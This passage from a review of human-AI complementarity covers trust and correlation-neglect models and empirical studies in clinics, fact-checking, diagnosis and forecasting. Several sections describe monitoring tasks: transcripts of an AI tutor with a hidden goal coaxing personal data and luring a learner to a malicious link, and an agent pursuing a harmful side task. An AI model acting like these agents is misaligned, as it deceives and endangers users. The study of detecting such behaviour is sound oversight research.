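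They then assume that the person knows how accurate both parties are but ignores the overlap. Suppose someone estimates a quantity with a mean squared error of 1 when they have no information and 0.5 when they use their own, and they already have 70% of the AI's information. The table applies the model's formulas to three AIs.

| AI's information relative to the person's | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, ignoring overlap | Ideal person with AI | Best real option |
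|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.512 | 0.486 | Person alone |
| Equal | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.459 | Person with AI |
| 1.2 times as much | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.477 | 0.442 | AI alone |

With the weakest AI, the new information is worth 0.014 and the penalty is 0.026, so assistance makes the person's decisions worse. With the strongest AI, assistance helps the person, but the AI does better alone. An assisted person outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone only if the AI has between 0.8 and 1.06 times as much information as the person. This range depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. If they have less than half of it, assistance always beats the person working alone. In this example, if they have more than three quarters of it, an assisted person is never the best option.

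Kong and colleagues build a similar model for yes-or-no decisions and add trust, the factor by which a person scales the AI's evidence. A rational worker's weights depend on the strength of the evidence and on the overlap. If the person's information has strength τ_H, the AI's has strength τ_A, and a share λ of the AI's information is already known to the person, the weights are

own evidence: (τ_H − λτ_A) / (τ_H − λ²τ_A)
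AI's evidence: τ_H(1 − λ) / (τ_H − λ²τ_A)

For the three AIs in the table, the rational worker weights their own evidence by 0.86, 0.59 and 0.39, and the AI's by 0.40, 0.59 and 0.73. A worker who neglects the overlap but fully trusts the AI weights both by 1 in all three cases, so their decisions are ideal only when the worker and the AI are equally strong.

In the model, when both answers are equally likely, a fully trusting worker who neglects the overlap is at most about 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the same worker without the AI. If an AI lowers accuracy by much more than that, something else must be wrong, such as excessive trust.

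Distrust can protect a worker who counts evidence twice. Suppose such a worker is right 76.0% of the time alone, and an AI has half as much information, 90% of which the worker already knows. With the AI's help, the worker is right 75.3% of the time at full trust and 76.1% at a quarter of full trust. In general, assistance can harm such a worker only if the share of the AI's information that they already know is above 1 − β/2, where β is trust as a fraction of full trust. Urging staff to trust an AI more could therefore make their decisions worse if the AI is weak and mostly repeats what they know.

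With a stronger AI, distrust is usually the larger problem. Kong and colleagues split a worker's shortfall from the rational benchmark into two parts. The correlation-neglect cost is what the worker would still lose with full trust, and the undertrust cost is what full trust would recover. For the strongest AI in the table, a worker who ignores the overlap and has a quarter of full trust loses about 0.1 points to neglect and 1.1 to undertrust. Training people to trust the AI appropriately addresses undertrust, while training the AI to supply what people lack reduces the overlap they might neglect. Both measures describe a worker who blends evidence, whereas discrimination loss and reliance loss describe one who chooses between two recommendations.

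### What workers did with chatbots

Kong and colleagues tested their model on ChatBench, an existing dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers in their sample first answered alone and rated their confidence, then saw a response from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b and answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 answers by 315 workers and includes only cases in which the AI gave a definite answer.

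With the AI's help, the workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, but they would have reached about 83.8% by always copying the AI. The results differed between the two AIs.

| | AI alone | Workers with AI | Simulated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% | 87.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% | 78.1% |

The model's trust estimate was 0.285, so the workers gave the AI's evidence only about 29% of its rational weight. The estimate ranged from 0.22 to 0.37 depending on how the researchers handled extreme values.

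But the workers could not see the signal used in this estimate. Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence by its accuracy on each question over as many as 50 attempts. A worker saw only one response and could not tell how often the AI would repeat that answer. Some of the apparent distrust may therefore be sensible caution about a response of unknown reliability, which makes the attainability objection strong here.

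The data provide little evidence about correlation neglect. One method of estimating how well workers allowed for overlap gave 0.315 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another gave 1. The methods also gave different answers about which AI overlapped more with the workers. Kong and colleagues' preferred estimates of the overlap are 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. By subject, it was about 20% in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning. If those figures are right, there was little overlap for workers to neglect.

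The simulated rule shows what better-calibrated trust might achieve. When the worker and the AI disagreed, the rule used past answers to estimate how likely each was to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on the question, and chose the answer more likely to be right. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points.

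With Llama, the same procedure lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues attribute the drop to the rule having only two coarse signals, whereas workers could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning. A worker who notices an arithmetic slip in a solution has a good reason to reject it, however often the AI gets that question right. The drop is only about 15 answers, so chance may account for part of it.

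Kong and colleagues' model also underestimates these workers. With the estimates from the fit that gave a trust of 0.285, its formulas imply that Llama alone would be right about 82% of the time and the assisted workers about 76%, but the two were about equally accurate. The workers evidently gained something from reading the responses that a two-number model leaves out. A benchmark computed from those two numbers would therefore be too low for them.

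### Where people have come close

The endoscopists who achieved complementarity with an AI tool for diagnosing bowel lesions came closer to ideal behavior than the radiologists did. Carlo Reverberi and colleagues reported in 2022 that the doctors followed the tool more often when it was right than when it was wrong. They describe the doctors as weighing their own reliability against the tool's in each case, much as a Bayesian would.

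The endoscopists were slightly more accurate than their tool, while most of the radiologists were less accurate than theirs. People who favor their own judgment lose little when it deserves the most weight, so the same habit hurt the radiologists more. The fact-checkers also fit this pattern, since they matched the statistical classifier when the AI was unsure and its predictions gave them little information.

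Pairs of people can also combine their judgments well. In a 2010 experiment by Bahador Bahrami and colleagues, two people judged which of two brief displays contained a faint target. When they disagreed, they talked and agreed on an answer. When the partners had similar ability, the pair did better than its better member, but when their abilities were very different, it did worse. The researchers explained both results by assuming that the partners told each other how confident they were and gave both partners' confidence equal weight.

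If s₁ and s₂ are the partners' sensitivities to the target, this model gives the pair a sensitivity of (s₁ + s₂)/√2. The ideal for independent judgments is √(s₁² + s₂²). The two are equal when the partners are equally sensitive, so such a pair can reach the benchmark without knowing anything about each other's reliability. But if the partners' sensitivities are 3 and 1, the pair's is 2.83, which is lower than the better partner's alone and below the ideal of 3.16. With equal credit, the pair does worse than its better partner alone whenever the weaker partner has less than about 41% of the stronger one's sensitivity.

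The pairs had an advantage over most people who work with AI. Each partner's confidence came from the same kind of judgment about the same display, and they could question each other about it. A radiologist who sees "40%" on a screen cannot ask what information was used to produce it. The ChatBench workers could at least read the chatbot's argument and look for mistakes, and with the weaker chatbot they did as well as the AI alone.

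## How much does combining still add when the AI is far more accurate?

Bahrami's pairs and the endoscopists combined judgments well when neither party was much more accurate than the other. Many current AI systems are much more accurate than the people who work with them, and Xu and colleagues measured what combining adds in that situation. They gathered 1,886 questions from nine sources, including graduate-level science, long stories, chains of web lookups, logic puzzles and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, answered each question 20 times, and they took its most frequent answer as its response. Three to five people from a pool of about 420 online workers, who could search the internet, also answered each question.

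The researchers dropped one set of factual questions because the model got 98.3% of them right, which left 1,586. They used 634 of these to recalibrate the model's and the people's confidence and to fit the rules, and tested on the other 952. On those, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority of three people 49.9%.

They tried four rules for choosing between the two answers:

- Use the people's answer when the model's confidence is below a threshold.
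- Use it when the model's confidence is below one threshold and the people's is above another.
- Use it when the model's confidence is below a threshold and also no higher than the people's.
- Always follow whichever party is more confident.

The second and third rules tied for the best result, 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points, or four questions out of 952. Three of the four were web lookups and one was a science question. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain that small, so it cannot show that the true gain is above zero.

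The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so an oracle that always knew which of them to trust would have gained about 22 times as much as the best rule.

### Why confidence did not find the right questions

These percentages imply that the model was right and the people wrong on about 28% of the questions. When only one of the two was right, it was the model about three times out of four. By Bayes' rule, a pattern of confidence justifies following the people only if it is more than three times as likely when they alone are right as when the model alone is right. The larger the gap in accuracy, the stronger this evidence has to be.

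The model's confidence was informative on most tasks, and the best of 39 confidence measures reached an AUC of 0.81 across all tasks. But low confidence mostly marked questions that were hard for everyone. On the 122 test questions where the model was least confident for the type of task, it was right 37.7% of the time, while the majority answer among people was right 35.2% of the time. Handing all of these questions to people would have lowered accuracy.

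On the three sets of suspicious transcripts, every measure of the model's confidence had an AUC of about 0.50, which is no better than chance, and recalibration cannot fix this. In one set, where an agent might be pursuing a harmful side task, the model was confident throughout and wrong about 40% of the time.

The mistakes followed a pattern. In transcripts of an AI tutor with a hidden goal, people noticed when the tutor was coaxing personal information out of a learner, while the model detected suspicious links. A rule based on the type of threat might have used this pattern, which confidence does not capture.

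### Showing people the model's two best guesses

Xu and colleagues also tried to improve people's accuracy on the questions where the model was least confident. A new group saw the model's two most likely answers to each question, with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%.

Most of the improvement came on questions the model had got right, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions it had got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The researchers call this overreliance, though the advice didn't make people less accurate on the questions the model got wrong. The advice mostly helped people on questions the model could already answer, so it added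 little to what the two could achieve together. An oracle choosing between the model and the majority of assisted people would have been right on 51.6% of these questions, compared with 53.3% for an oracle choosing between the model and unassisted people.

In a second kind of help, the model split each question into smaller ones, and people were asked only about the parts it was unsure of. This worked for chains of web lookups, but on the suspicious transcripts every final answer was wrong. In one transcript, a tutor was trying to get a learner to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model broke the task into ten questions about weeds, groundcover and cats, and none about the tutor's behavior.

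### When handing over the doubtful cases works

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same method and got a clear gain. It tested a fact-checking model built at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The fact-checker searched the web and rated each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of ratings that agreed. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual online workers and 80.6% for their majority vote.

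The researchers gave people the 280 sentences on which the model's confidence was 62% or lower. The model was right on 60.5% of these, and people's majority answer was right on 71.3%. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

The gain from any such rule is the share of cases handed over, multiplied by the people's advantage on those cases.

| | Share handed over | People there | AI there | Effect on overall accuracy (points) |
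|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 14.6% | 71.3% | 60.5% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5-mini's least confident questions | 12.8% | 35.2% | 37.7% | −0.3 |

The overall gap in accuracy was 7 points in the first study and 19 in the second, but the result depends on the gap among the doubtful cases. The sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence were hard for the model but only moderately hard for people. The 1.6-point gain is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain. Other thresholds up to 74% also gave gains.

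They then tried nine ways of helping people with the doubtful sentences. The only one that significantly raised accuracy was showing the model's search results and selected quotations without its reasoning or verdict. This helped when the model's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Displays that combined the reasoning and the verdict made people less accurate on sentences the model had misjudged.

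With a majority vote of people who saw only the evidence, the combination reached 91.3%. Some of that improvement may come from practice, because workers from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unassisted workers had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the combination with them reached 90.3%. Showing workers the evidence no longer helped in that round.

### Doctors who overrule a better program

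A formula for combining the two answers can ignore the person's. In a clinic, the doctor usually makes the final decision, so the gain depends on which answer the doctor chooses when the two disagree. Campagner and colleagues give two conditions for a gain. "Human Correction" holds if the AI is wrong more often than right in cases where the final decision sides with the doctor against the AI. "Algorithmic Correction" holds if the doctor's first answer is wrong more often than right in cases where the final decision sides with the AI against that answer. If the doctor always keeps an answer that both gave, the team is more accurate than either alone exactly when both conditions hold.

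The proof is by counting cases. Compared with the AI alone, the team gains one case each time the doctor rightly overrules the AI and loses one each time the doctor wrongly overrules it. Compared with the doctor alone, the team gains one case each time the doctor rightly switches to the AI's answer and loses one each time the doctor wrongly switches. If the AI is more accurate than the doctor, a team that beats the AI also beats the doctor, so only Human Correction needs checking.

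Doctors sometimes abandon an answer they share with the tool, and a more general theorem also counts those cases. In the study of bowel lesions, doctors overruled the tool rightly 954 times and wrongly 251 times, a net gain of 703. They also corrected 245 errors they had shared with the tool and abandoned 173 right answers they had shared with it, a net gain of 72. Together, the doctors and the tool therefore got 775 more of the 10,580 cases right than the tool did alone. Because the conditions count past decisions, they can't predict whether a new tool will help, but a hospital can use them to see which kind of disagreement is lowering its accuracy.

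Campagner and colleagues applied them to seven clinical studies. The last two columns of the table come from their counts.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Disagreements the doctor won | Doctor right in those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 87% | 46% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 68% | 41% |
| Risk of intestinal bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 70% | 39% |
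| Inflamed small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 74% | 49% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 56% | 83% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 73% | 59% |
| Bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 47% | 79% |

In the first four studies, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and the team did worse than the AI. In the other three, the doctors were at least as accurate as the AI, and the team beat both. Algorithmic Correction held in all seven studies, while Human Correction failed in the first four.

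The researchers call this the "dominance trap". By their counts, doctors overruled the AI too often in the four studies where the team fell short. The doctors won between 68% and 87% of the disagreements, although the AI was right in more than half of them. This is evidence against the researchers' suggestion that a strong AI makes people rely on it too much and stop correcting its errors.

A stronger AI makes Human Correction harder to achieve even if doctors do not change their behavior. On intestinal bleeding, the AI was right in 68% of disagreements, so doctors who overruled it at random would have been right in 32% of their overrulings. The doctors were actually right in 39%, so they had some ability to recognize the AI's mistakes, which Campagner and colleagues note is a form of metacognitive sensitivity. But they needed to be right in more than 50% to improve on the AI alone.

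The even split between the studies is suggestive, but there are only seven of them. In five, the AI was simulated, so the experimenters chose how often it was wrong and on which cases. The X-ray study, which had the largest gain, used a real system but only 12 images.

### Diagnosis by mixed groups

A more favorable result comes from a task with a huge number of possible answers. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where physicians practice diagnosis, and 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses that physicians had submitted. Five language models from 2023 and early 2024 (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B) each listed their five most likely diagnoses for the same cases.

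To combine the lists, a program translated every diagnosis into a standard medical vocabulary, so that different names for one disease counted as the same answer. A diagnosis earned one point for being listed first, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The program multiplied these points by a weight based on the source's past accuracy. All physicians shared one weight, and each model had its own.

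Suppose a physician and two models, all weighted equally, each rank a different disease first and sarcoidosis second. Each first choice gets one point and sarcoidosis gets one and a half, so the group's answer is a disease that nobody ranked first. An oracle that picks only among first choices could never give that answer, so this method can sometimes beat it.

The best model left the right diagnosis off its list in 34% of cases and the worst model in 54%, compared with 49% for single physicians and 22% for groups of five. When the best model missed the diagnosis, a single physician had listed it about 30% of the time. The combined lists of one physician and the best model therefore included the right diagnosis in about 76% of cases, compared with 66% for the model alone.

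The combined list was better than either party's own for all five models, and mixed groups also beat groups of only physicians or only models. The models tended to agree with one another even on wrong diagnoses, while a physician and a model usually made different mistakes. With more than 83,000 disorders to choose from, a physician and a model who are both wrong rarely name the same one, so a diagnosis on both lists is probably right. On a yes-or-no question, by contrast, they would always give the same wrong answer.

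The gain from combining was smallest for the best model and largest for the worst, so it has probably shrunk as models have improved. The researchers also expect smaller gains in practice, because the platform's editors may leave out the common, simple cases that make up much of a doctor's work.

### Forecasting

Evidence on forecasts is mixed, and much of it concerns combinations of models without people. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) combined models' forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Many leading models made such similar predictions that adding another helped little. Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, added more than its accuracy alone would suggest because its forecasts were less like the others'. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that groups of models can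 approach the accuracy of human crowds and that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one.

People's forecasts could improve on a more accurate model's, but they didn't in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a study of a tournament in predicting the success of new ventures. Combining the best human expert with the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, gave a correlation of 0.67 with the actual results, lower than the model's own. Every larger group of people, models or both also had a lower correlation than Gemini alone.

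These combinations were simple averages and votes, which can hide useful information. Suppose a model's forecasts have a correlation of 0.7 with the results, an expert's have 0.5, and the two sets of forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Weighting them equally gives a correlation of 0.69 with the results, slightly worse than the model alone. The best weights, which give the model three times as much weight as the expert, raise it to 0.72. The tournament is therefore good evidence against averaging a strong model with a weaker expert, but weak evidence that the expert had nothing to add. But finding the best weights requires past results, which don't exist for a new kind of venture.

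### The newest models tested

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) repeated Xu and colleagues' work with more questions and newer models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. In July and August 2026 they collected answers from 416 online workers to 3,957 questions, most of which involved judging an AI's behavior or checking facts.

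They express the room for improvement, meaning the share of questions on which people are right and the AI wrong, as

room = (people's accuracy × AI's error rate) − covariance of their mistakes

The first part is how much room for improvement there would be if the person's and the AI's mistakes were unrelated. The covariance is positive when they tend to get the same questions wrong. The table applies the formula to both studies' test questions, in percentage points. The last row gives the best rule for combining the AI with people who worked without its help.

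| | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of people | 49.9 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Accuracy of AI | 68.9 | 67.0 | 64.9 |
| Room if mistakes were unrelated | 15.5 | 21.3 | 22.7 |
| Actual room | 8.9 | 12.1 | 13.2 |
| Gain from the best rule | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Removing the accuracy gap increased the room for improvement from combining by about a third or a half, and shared mistakes reduced it by around 40% in every column. The largest loss came at the last step, where the best rule captured less than a tenth of the remaining room. The AUC was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's, and 0.64 for the level of agreement among the people. These signals are too weak to show which party to follow in most disagreements.

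Even the 0.9-point gain slightly overstates the method's benefit, because it comes from the rule that turned out best on the test questions. Nearly all of Sonnet's gain came from two sets of factual questions. Across Shi and colleagues' 260 combinations of task, model, confidence measure and kind of assistance, the best rule for each did 0.3 points worse on average than the better party alone. Some of the fitted rules ignored people, including one for Gemini that followed the model on every question, as the rational baseline does.

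They also tested whether the type of question could replace confidence as a signal. They wrote out the patterns that Xu and colleagues had found, such as people's skill at noticing manipulation, and had GPT-5.4-mini use them to assign each question to itself or to people. This did about one point worse than using the model for everything, a difference that chance could explain. The patterns evidently did not transfer from one collection of tasks to another.

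Assistance made people's answers more like the AI's. Workers who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without its confidence, were almost as accurate overall as unassisted workers (61.7% versus 62.5%). But on the questions Sonnet got wrong, assisted workers were right only 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for unassisted workers. The researchers cannot show that they assigned workers to groups at random, so differences between the workers may explain part of this gap.

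People and AI were nearly equal in this study partly because the researchers kept only tasks on which a trial model was right less than 70% of the time. The most common reason for rejecting a task was that the AI was close to perfect. On one rejected task it was right 96% of the time, so choosing between its answers and people's could have added at most 4 percentage points.

The Gaussian model used earlier for shared mistakes gives an estimate of how much an ideal decision-maker could gain on such tasks. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions and its scores correlate at 0.4 with a person's. If the person's confidence may never count against their own answer, they add nothing unless they are right more than about 74% of the time. A person who is right 85% of the time raises the pair's accuracy to 95.5%, with a tenth fewer errors than the AI makes alone.
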